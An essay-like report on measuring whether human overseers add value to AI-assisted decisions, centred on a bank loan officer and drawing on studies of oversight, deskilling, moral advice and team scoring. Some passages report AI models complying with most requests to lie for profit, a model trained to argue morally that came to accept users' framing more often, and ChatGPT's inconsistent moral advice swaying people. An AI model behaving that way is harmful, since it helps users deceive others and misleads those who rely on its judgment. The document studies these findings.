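In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo, Hullman and colleagues measure how much the human's input contributes. They value information by how much it would improve the decisions of a perfectly rational decision maker.

Suppose 60 of 100 sets of papers are genuine. Someone who knows only that does best by accepting them all, and gets 60 right. If someone who made perfect use of all the evidence would get all 100 right, the evidence is worth 40 more correct answers. If this ideal decision maker would get 86 right using only the AI system's output, that output provides 26 of the 40, or 65% of the possible value. If they would get 66 right using only the officer's judgments, those judgments provide 6 of the 40, or 15%.

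To find out whether she adds anything, we need to know how much better the ideal decision maker would do with both her judgments and the AI system's output than with the output alone. Neither percentage measures this. If the output alone allows 86 correct answers and including her judgments raises that to 90, she adds four. If the number stays at 86, she adds nothing, because her judgments repeat what the output already contains.

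Guo, Hullman and colleagues found the 65% share for AI predictions and the 15% share for unaided human decisions in an experiment with videos of faces. When the participants then saw the AI's predictions and decided again, their new decisions carried only 30% of the possible value, less than half of what the predictions alone contained. The researchers link this to earlier findings that people are bad at telling when an AI is right.

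The AI also relied more than the participants did on whether a face flickered, and less on whether the person had dark skin. A human can therefore differ from the AI without adding anything useful, so the test has to measure the gain in correct answers, not the amount of disagreement.

This method can guide improvements as well as audits. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests looking for signals that add little to the AI's predictions but a lot to the human's decisions, and designing explanations that draw attention to them. If officers keep missing mismatched deposits that the AI system catches, the screen should show them those deposits. But the calculated gain is what an ideal decision maker could achieve, and a real team will usually achieve less.

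### The conditions for effective oversight

When an audit finds that the human's input adds no skill, the bank needs to know why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The bank can check which of these she lacks.

Causal power is a person's ability to influence the system in ways that matter to their goals. A loan officer who is formally allowed to override a recommendation still lacks it in practice if every override needs the signature of a manager who never gives one, or if the refusal letter goes out before she opens the file. People seem to notice when they lack causal power. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than the others and saw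 a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) breaks this down into knowledge of the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The officer needs to see the payslip, not only a score. She also needs to know which kinds of applicant the AI system tends to misjudge and what will happen if she overrides it.

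She can have this access for some risks but not others. She can catch a forged payslip if she has the payslip and the employer's telephone number. But individual files don't show her the pattern of refusals across groups, so the bank has to give that check to someone who sees the totals.

Self-control covers acting autonomously and staying focused on the task. A seizure would remove it completely, but in a bank the usual threat is a heavy workload. An officer with 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and by the afternoon she may be looking at payslips without taking them in. Sterz and colleagues point out that self-control is often a prerequisite for the other conditions, since someone who cannot concentrate will not learn the facts or intervene in time.

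Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. If the bank pays her by the number of files she closes, she has a reason not to ring an employer about a doubtful payslip. Sterz and colleagues would not count her as effective even if she had the power, knowledge and attention to act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could encourage good ones.

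An officer can meet all four conditions and still fail the swap test, because the AI system may already be right in every case where she would be. The bank might still reasonably keep her, because a fault that appears once in five years will be missing from most annual records, and an audit of those records can't show what she would do about it.

### Automation bias and approval without scrutiny

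Automation bias is the tendency to trust an AI's output too much and defer to it. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that doctors may do this even when their own judgment is more accurate. It also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which doctors who have seen an AI make mistakes become reluctant to use it at all. An officer with automation bias accepts a payslip she would have queried on her own, and one with algorithm aversion ignores a query from the AI that she should have followed up.

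Approval without scrutiny is a different failure, because the officer never forms a judgment that the AI system could sway. Crick warns that having a human in the loop can hide delegation to the machine. Training the officer to be more sceptical won't help if she has no time to open the file.

These failures are hard to detect from how often she agrees with the AI system. An officer who approves everything unread nearly always agrees with it, but so does a careful officer whose AI system is nearly always right. The bank can tell the two apart by checking whether she opened the payslip before she decided, and by planting a few test files whose recommendations it knows are wrong. The swap test helps less here because, if she always follows the recommendation, look-alike files get the same decision and no swap changes anything. The regulator then learns only that there is no evidence of skill.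 Scoring her overrides is part of measuring the whole team's performance.

### Whether working with AI erodes skill

An officer whose input adds skill today may not add any in three years. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a decline in clinicians' existing skills because automation leaves them less independent practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

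In a 2025 retrospective study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed *without* AI at four centres in Poland. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI software with the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

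The review objects that the study did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, that the periods were short, and that the data came from a single country. Patients may have differed between the periods, and detection may have changed with the season or some wider trend. The study is therefore an early warning and does not prove that the software caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

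| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. Their later rate was not reliably different from their starting rate, so they did better with the software but did not clearly learn from it. Of the 13 doctors, six found growths less often at the end and five found them more often.

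The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that Budzyń's doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when they performed the unassisted ones, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill might fall during regular AI use and recover afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on, which suggests how skill could fall.

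The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Doctors estimated the size of growths by eye, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The patients in that phase also differed somewhat from those in the first. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

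The Polish design is more relevant to the bank because the bank's officers will keep using the AI system. Each month, the bank could withhold the system's output from a small random sample of files and compare the officers' unaided judgments with the examiner's findings. Random selection would answer the objection about differing cases, and enough months of data would show seasonal changes. The bank should look at new officers separately, because someone who has only judged payslips with the system's help has no earlier skill to lose, and the Norwegian results give little reason to expect her to acquire that skill just by using the system.

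### What the law asks of the human

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between those who build a system and those who use it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

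These duties overlap with three of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. Authority corresponds to causal power, competence and training correspond to epistemic access, and awareness of automation bias corresponds to part of self-control. But neither article requires evidence that the human improves the decisions. A bank could comply by training its officers and giving them a working override button, even if a swap test found that the officers added nothing.

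The Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts tools for detecting financial fraud. The lending team's estimate of repayment therefore counts as high-risk, but a separate tool that only looks for forged payslips may not.

The bank also has more time than the Act first allowed. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties for the category that includes credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for some other high-risk systems to August 2028. The regulation left the oversight duties unchanged. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that European banks welcomed the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU has only postponed the deadlines and left the Act's real problems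 unsolved.

States have agreed on much less about weapons. They negotiate under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may include a weapon that a human supervises in practice.

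The experts weakened the wording on the human's part over successive drafts. Their *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By August 2026 the draft had shortened this to "human judgement and control" and listed specific measures, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) valued as practical guidance. The September report changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

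States already read the phrase differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. In the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia agrees that human control matters but wants each state to choose its form. Neither position commits a state to checking whether the person who approves a strike has any information that the targeting system lacks.

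JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC regretted this and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it binds them.

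## Judging human input to ethical decisions

The swap test needs known correct answers, and nobody can recheck the fairness of a refusal the way an examiner rechecks a payslip. Philosophers disagree about whether ethics has objective answers. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) notes that philosophers also disagree about whether intentions or outcomes make an action right.

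People who agree that lending should be fair may still want incompatible things. Suppose a score sorts applicants into a high-risk class, half of whom would default, and a low-risk class, none of whom would. The bank refuses everyone in the high-risk class. In one group of 100 applicants, 60 are high-risk, so 30 would default and 70 would repay. In another group of 100, 20 are high-risk, so 10 would default and 90 would repay. Applicants in the same risk class are equally likely to default whichever group they belong to, which is one notion of fairness. But the bank refuses 30 of the 70 applicants who would repay in the first group (43%) and 10 of the 90 in the second (11%), which is unfair by another notion. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can satisfy all of people's notions of fairness at once.

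### An accurate refusal on an unfair ground

Suppose a man applies for a loan to replace his car, and his papers are genuine. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%. Among applicants with his income, savings and payment record, 7 in 100 default, so he would normally get the loan. But the AI system also has data about relatives. Among similar applicants with a brother or sister who has defaulted, 12 in 100 default. The man's sister defaulted two years ago, so the system recommends refusal.

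The estimate is correct. If the officer overrides every recommendation of this kind, 12 in 100 loans will fail, which is more than the bank accepts, and she will score below the AI system in an audit of accuracy. But if she follows the recommendation, the bank will refuse the man because of something his sister did. He didn't borrow her money or guarantee her loan, and nothing he does can change her record.

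The bank could reply that it is predicting his behaviour, not blaming him for hers, and that other borrowers pay for defaults through higher interest. This is a good reason to care about risk, but it doesn't show that every fact that predicts risk is fair to use. Few people would accept a refusal based on skin colour, even if skin colour predicted default.

### Standards that need no answer key

The easiest standard to test is consistency, which means deciding similar cases the same way. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) calls it an uncontroversial ethical requirement. The regulator can show the officer the same file twice, a month apart, with a different name on it each time. If the officer grants the loan once and refuses it once, one of the decisions must be wrong. But passing the test doesn't show that the decisions are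 right, because the AI system would pass perfectly by refusing every applicant whose brother or sister has defaulted.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports the same gap in a language model that was rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. Afterwards, the model's verdicts changed less when researchers reordered the material, but it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often and did worse at matching fables to their morals. The decline in fable matching is debatable because the test allows only one correct moral per fable. Still, a regulator who checked only for consistency would have concluded that the model had improved.

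Sensitivity to the relevant reasons is a more demanding standard. A decision should change when a morally relevant fact changes, and otherwise stay the same. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar condition for human control of autonomous systems, that they must respond to the moral reasons of humans.

The regulator can test the officer by changing one fact in a file at a time. The decision about the brother should stay the same if his sister had repaid her loan or if he had a different surname. It might reasonably change if he had missed three payments of his own, or if he had guaranteed his sister's loan, because he would then owe the money himself.

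This test identifies what is wrong with the AI system's recommendation. It also requires less agreement than an answer key, because people who disagree about whether the man should get a loan may still agree that his surname is irrelevant. But someone has to list the relevant reasons, and many ethical disputes are about what belongs on that list. The test also doesn't determine how much weight each reason deserves.

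Another standard is whether the officer can justify the decision to the people it affects. The man could accept "Your instalments would take half your income" as a reason, even if he is disappointed, but he could fairly reject "Your sister defaulted". Having to give reasons exposes hidden grounds and gives him something to contest. But a fluent speaker can justify almost anything. The model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* learned to argue for any moral framework the researchers assigned to it, always in the same confident tone. And some people judge well but explain themselves badly. The regulator should therefore compare the officer's stated reasons with her decisions on the altered files. If she cites income but her decisions change with the sister's record, her justification is false.

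The bank could also compare her decisions with considered public judgment, meaning what citizens conclude after hearing the facts and arguments. This would give the standard some democratic authority and produce a score. But it could also let the majority's views override a minority's interests, an objection Tolmeijer and colleagues raise to the *Moral Machine*, a project that collected people's preferences about how self-driving cars should behave in accidents. Citizens may also consult chatbots before they answer, in which case the score would partly measure her agreement with the chatbots.

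The last standard assesses the person rather than the single decision. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, good ethical judgment comes from virtue. A person learns through long practice to notice what matters in a situation, care about it and act on it. Virtue is useful where no rule settles the case, and it includes the courage to override a recommendation when that is inconvenient. This standard is the hardest to audit. A kind officer may be kinder to people who resemble her, and people's opinions of their own virtue are poor evidence. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 79% of the participants considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

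The altered files are the best starting point for an audit. Considered public judgment can help determine which reasons are relevant, and the auditor can then check the officer's explanations against her decisions. A file altered only in irrelevant ways already tests consistency, so no separate test is needed. Virtue matters more when the bank chooses and trains its officers than when a regulator reviews their files.

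### Whether anyone is a moral expert

If moral experts existed and we could identify them, the regulator could ask one to assess the officer's decisions. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that such expertise is possible. He reasoned that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather information and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages.

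The main objection is that the supposed experts disagree and there is no independent way to tell which of them is right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates this with MedEthEx, an early AI system that learned from a medical ethicist how to weigh four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at best predict what its own trainer would say.

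People can have some kinds of ethical expertise even when they disagree about hard cases. We can check whether someone knows the facts, notices a consideration that others missed or spots a bad argument, even when we can't check the final verdict. An experienced loan officer may have this partial expertise without being an authority on what is right.

People disagree about whether humans have better moral judgment than AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, summarise one argument for human superiority, which is that moral judgment requires experiences such as joy and suffering. Several experiments have found that an AI's moral advice does not seem worse than a good human adviser's, though we might expect it to if this argument were right.

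In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. The participants rated evaluations by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, above those by humans. But university students wrote the human evaluations, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.

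In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues used a stronger human comparison. They compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

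Meincke and colleagues addressed two weaknesses of this research. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less, and they included raters with relevant training. Participants choosing between two unlabelled answers preferred the AI's in 57% of cases. The figure was 59.6% for the public, 51.3% for business students and 55.5% for a small panel of ethics scholars and clergy. Only the result for the public was statistically significant on its own, so the experts' choices are compatible with no preference.

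In the main experiment, with 642 participants, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser before people had seen any advice. Among those who saw both pieces of advice with their sources, 53.2% of choices favoured the human's advice, compared with 46.3% among those who saw the advice without sources. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the question, asking the first group whom they would rather have advice from and the other groups which advice was more useful.

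These studies undermine the claim that humans give visibly better moral advice just because they are human. They measured what people thought of the AI's advice, so they don't show that it is correct. A high rating can't reveal a moral expert if there are none, and even if there are some, the public may not be able to recognise them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some scepticism, given how difficult the column's dilemmas are.

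The column also leaves out the skill of noticing ethical problems, which matters in a bank. Its readers write in because they have already noticed one. The officer handling the case of the man whose sister defaulted gets a file with a score on it, and she won't notice the problem unless she asks what the score depends on.

AI may also be better than people at thinking of ways out of a dilemma. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared alternatives written by humans with those of three language models in 100 cases. Human compromises won 29.3% of their overall comparisons, and human attempts to reframe the dilemma won 23.7%. Humans came closest to the models on the feasibility of their reframed alternatives, winning 43% of those comparisons. An officer who knows what the bank can offer may therefore contribute more by choosing among a model's suggestions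 than by inventing her own.

### Human control in medical triage

Triage, the sorting of patients by priority, is an ethical decision when there are too few beds. In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues had seven healthcare professionals run a simulated emergency unit during a pandemic. In each round, they sent 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. They first worked alone and then with an AI in three arrangements:

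- The AI gave advice, and the human made every decision.
- The AI divided the patients between itself and the human and passed on the moral dilemmas. The human could change the division.
- The AI made every decision, following values that the human had entered in a questionnaire beforehand. The human could watch but not intervene.

The questionnaire in the last arrangement can miss much of a person's moral judgment. The AI gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. It then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each social factor that the human wanted to count, such as age or having children. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 for the ward. With four such factors, a severely ill patient could lose a full point and go to the ward, while a patient with average symptoms could gain one and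 qualify for intensive care. A professional who ticked four mild preferences might never have intended them to outweigh the severity of a patient's symptoms.

The professionals felt most in control when the AI only advised them. When it decided alone, they were uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for the decisions, even though it was applying their own stated values. But they could feel in control without judging independently. Many changed their minds when the AI disagreed with them. The researchers had built its advice from the choices of ten people who were not experts, but one professional explained that "all those other doctors probably know best".

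That study relied on interviews, so it couldn't show which arrangement led to better decisions. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) measured this in a follow-up with 21 participants who had no medical background. A triage expert determined which decisions complied with a simplified version of the Dutch ethical guidelines. Only 54% complied, partly because there were too few beds to follow the guidelines for everyone.

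Compliance with the guidelines was highest when the human and the AI divided the patients, and next highest when the AI gave advice. When the AI decided everything, compliance was not reliably higher than when the human worked alone. One reason may be that participants planned ahead. Some went against the guidelines and sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, to keep an intensive care bed for someone worse off. Breaking the guidelines once could let them comply more often overall. The AI could not adapt to such changes of plan.

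The participants always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement over that round, but it can't explain the differences between the three AI arrangements, which came in random order. Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ reliably between arrangements, even though one arrangement gave them no way to intervene. A bank should therefore not rely on officers' reports that they feel in control.

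Van den Bosch and colleagues also tried to measure whether decisions followed each participant's personal values. The average scores lay between −0.22 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1, so they found no connection. They suspect that their questionnaire measured values poorly. Anyone who plans to program an officer's values into a lending system would have the same difficulty measuring them.

### How AI advice changes moral judgments

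Tolmeijer and colleagues compared human and AI advisers. Their 428 participants, members of the public, played drone operators with 30 seconds for each decision. In one scenario, they had to choose where to deliver gas masks, for example between an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. Reasonable people could choose either the first option, which is the most likely to succeed, or the second, which saves the most people on average (about 44, against 28 for the first).

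Participants trusted the AI's abilities more than the human expert's (5.66 against 5.15) and its morals less (4.46 against 5.00), but they followed its advice at least as often. By the fourth decision, 38% departed from the AI's suggestion and 43% from the human's, although the two gave advice of the same quality. It made no reliable difference whether participants made the choice themselves or could only veto the expert's. So people may defer to a system on ethical questions while doubting its morals. However, the advisers never gave clearly bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have caught any.

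Krügel and colleagues tested unreliable advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers contained arguments sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to people who had to judge a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path.

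The advice shifted judgments in both versions, and in the pushing version it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who paid less attention may have been less affected, so the effect on a typical user could be smaller.

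Ikeda (2024) extended this work in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two classic dilemmas moved between versions towards whatever does the most good overall. An officer who consulted it before and after the update could have received different moral advice without knowing why. PsyPost reports on another study in which language models preferred inaction even more strongly than people do and had a bias between "yes" and "no" answers that people lack. An officer who asks an AI "Should I refuse this loan?" should therefore also ask "Should I grant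 it?" and check that the answers are consistent.

### Delegation and the value of a refusal

An officer can also contribute by refusing to do something wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when AI takes over the task. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

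| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were similar among those who did.

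Köbis and colleagues then had participants write instructions for human and AI agents. In the die-roll task, participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. Across this task and a tax-reporting task, humans carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. General reminders about fairness often failed to stop the models. An explicit ban on the specific lie, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

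Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about people who delegate do not depend on the model, because the machines in those experiments were simple programs. The stakes were only a few cents, though, and delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people were no less considerate when a partner had chosen to delegate a decision to an AI than when the AI had taken over at random.

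The dial resembles how banks use automated systems. A manager who would never write "refuse people whose relatives have defaulted" can tell a system to minimise losses, and the system may find that rule by itself. Before such systems, someone would have had to give the order to an officer, who might have objected. If the officer now only confirms the system's recommendations, the bank has lost that safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it.

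### Losing moral skill and training it

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that technology can cause moral deskilling, much as machines once made craftsmen's skills obsolete. People acquire moral skills through practice, by facing situations, judging what to do, acting and learning from the result. If machines take over those situations, people get less practice, so those who have the skills may lose them and beginners may never develop them. Vallor's examples include automated weapons and care robots. She also thought technology could strengthen moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing it in that direction.

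In the bank, an officer who has confirmed a system's refusals for five years may stop asking whether the grounds for them are fair. She would then be least able to help in the unusual cases the bank keeps her for. The triage experiments are consistent with the start of this process, since the professionals disengaged when the AI decided everything, and the lay participants felt less moral strain. But each experiment took only a few hours, so it could not show a lasting loss of skill. Even for colonoscopy, where skill is much easier to measure, the evidence is mixed. An officer also practises moral judgment outside work, as a parent or a neighbour, whereas a doctor performs colonoscopies only at work. But a bank has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so an officer's judgment could decline for years before anyone noticed.

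One reply is that AI can train moral skill instead of replacing it. In 2020, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant", an AI that helps people examine their own reasoning through dialogue. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggest asking a chatbot for alternative arguments. At the bank, the officer could first write down her decision and reasons, and the AI could then ask whether she would decide the same way if the sister had repaid. It could also generate practice files with hidden unfair grounds, which would give new officers more experience than ordinary work does.

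*Limitations of Computational Morality* gives one reason for caution, quoting the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier to act *as if* one were more intelligent, by using AI, than to become so. An officer who asks excellent questions when using the assistant may ask none without it. A model that accepts its user's framing, like the one in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, would also make a poor Socratic partner because it would rarely challenge her. *Moral Reflection with AI Necessary or Redundant?* (2022) argues that supporting individuals is the wrong approach because the problems are institutional. For example, if the bank penalises officers for every override, better moral reasoning will mainly make them unhappier.

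The reply is plausible, but nobody in these studies tested it. To test it, the bank would have to train some officers with the assistant and others without it, then give both groups altered files several months later with no AI available. If the officers trained with the assistant noticed more unfair grounds, they would have learned something from it.

### What a skilled contribution would contain

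Return to the man whose sister defaulted. A skilled contribution by the officer would contain the following:

1. **Finding the ground.** She asks what pushed the estimate above 10% and discovers that it was the sister's default. She can do this only if the system shows her.
2. **Checking the facts that could make it relevant.** She asks whether he guaranteed the loan or is paying his sister's debts. If he sends her €300 a month, that is an expense of his own, and the bank may count it.
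3. **Stating what is wrong in general terms.** "People should not lose a loan because of a relative's conduct" applies to every applicant. "He seems like a decent man" does not.
4. **Admitting the cost.** She accepts that the estimate is accurate and that about 12 in 100 such loans will fail. If she pretends that the system has miscalculated, she is making a factual claim that the bank can refute.
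5. **Choosing a remedy that fits the objection.** A smaller loan looks like a reasonable compromise. But if the only reason for making it smaller is the sister's default, the bank is still penalising him for it.
6. **Deciding, and giving the real reason.** She grants the loan if the bank's rules allow it, or refers it to someone with the authority to do so. She records the reason in a form that she could show to him, or to an applicant whom she refuses.
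7. **Raising the rule itself.** She reports the ground to the credit department, because the system will recommend refusing the next such applicant too, perhaps to an officer who doesn't ask.

AI could take over some of this work. If the bank adds a language model that flags questionable grounds, the officer no longer contributes by finding them, though she may still contribute by checking the facts or refusing to apply the rule. An override alone is not evidence of skill, since she might have granted the loan because she liked the man. The regulator can test this by giving her the same file with a less likeable applicant.

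## Measuring how well the team decides as a whole

An officer can add skill to a team that still decides worse than its AI system would alone. Suppose that for every forged payslip she catches that the system missed, she rejects three genuine ones the system had accepted. She may pass the swap test, but the team makes more errors because of her. The regulator therefore has to score the team's final decisions and compare that score with what each member scores alone.

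*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards for comparing a human-AI team with its members. A team shows augmentation if it decides better than the human alone, and synergy if it decides better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

### Three scores on the same files

The comparison only makes sense if both members answer the same question, so suppose the officers and the AI system both judge whether applicants' papers are genuine. The regulator would proceed like this:

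1. Draw files at random from the team's ordinary work, including refused applications, and have an independent examiner establish which papers are genuine.
2. Run the version of the AI system that the bank actually uses on every file.
3. Have officers judge every file without the system's output.
4. Several weeks later, have the same officers judge the same files with the output in front of them. Half of them should do steps 3 and 4 in the opposite order, so that practice favours neither arrangement.
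5. Count the correct answers of the officers alone, the system alone and the team.
6. For each file, note who was right and whether the officer overrode the system.

All three scores must cover the same cases. If the bank sends officers only the doubtful cases, an officer who gets 80% of them right may be better than a system that gets 88% right across all cases.

Suppose the regulator checks 1,000 sets of papers in this way, with these results when the officers and the system work separately:

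| | AI system right | AI system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Officer wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

They disagree on 180 files. Papers are either genuine or not, so one of the two is right each time. Someone who always picked the right answer would judge 930 files correctly. That is the most anyone can get by choosing between their answers, because both are wrong on the other 70.

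When the officers see the system's output, they override it in 60 cases. Their overrides correct 25 of the system's errors and add 35 new ones, so the team gets 880 + 25 − 35 = 870 cases right. This is augmentation, because the team gets 70 more right than the officers alone, but not synergy, because it gets 10 fewer right than the system alone.

### What the overrides have to achieve

If the AI system alone gets A files right and the officers make n overrides, of which r are right, the team's score is

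A + r − (n − r) = A + 2r − n.

On yes-or-no questions, the team beats the AI system only if more than half of the team's overrides of the system's answers are right. If there are several possible answers, an override may replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged, so the right overrides only need to outnumber those that replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The officers in the example had some success in choosing when to override the system. If they had overridden it in all 180 disagreements, they would have been right 50 times, or 28%. They were right in 42% of the overrides they made, which is better but still less than half.

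The same result looks better on measures that compare the officers only with themselves. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) measures AI help for doctors with two such rates. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that doctors put right after seeing the AI's suggestion, and the misleading rate is the share of initially correct ones that they wrongly abandon. If the officers overrode the system only where their own judgment had differed from it, they accepted its answer in the other 120 disagreements, correcting 95 of their 200 errors (48%) and abandoning 25 of their 800 correct answers (3%). A bank could truthfully publish both figures without revealing that the system does better alone.

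The regulator should also allow for luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 60 overrides would get 25 or fewer right about 12% of the time, so this record doesn't prove that the officers make the decisions worse. To show synergy by the usual 5% convention, the officers would need to get at least 37 right.

Counting correct answers treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose accepting forged papers costs the bank four times as much as rejecting genuine ones. Then overriding the system to accept papers saves the bank money only if more than 80% of those overrides are right, while overriding it to reject papers does so if more than 20% are right. The bank should therefore set these costs before the test and score the two kinds of override separately.

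Checking a file also takes time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who either accepts a recommendation at once or works out the case herself. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs β, working out the case costs λ, and she gets it right with probability a. She does best to accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least

a − λ / (1 + β).

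With a = 0.8, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. She ignores the recommendation when the AI's confidence is below that, so the AI's accuracy on those files makes no difference to the team. A slightly less accurate system could therefore be a better partner if it were right more often on the files where it is confident.

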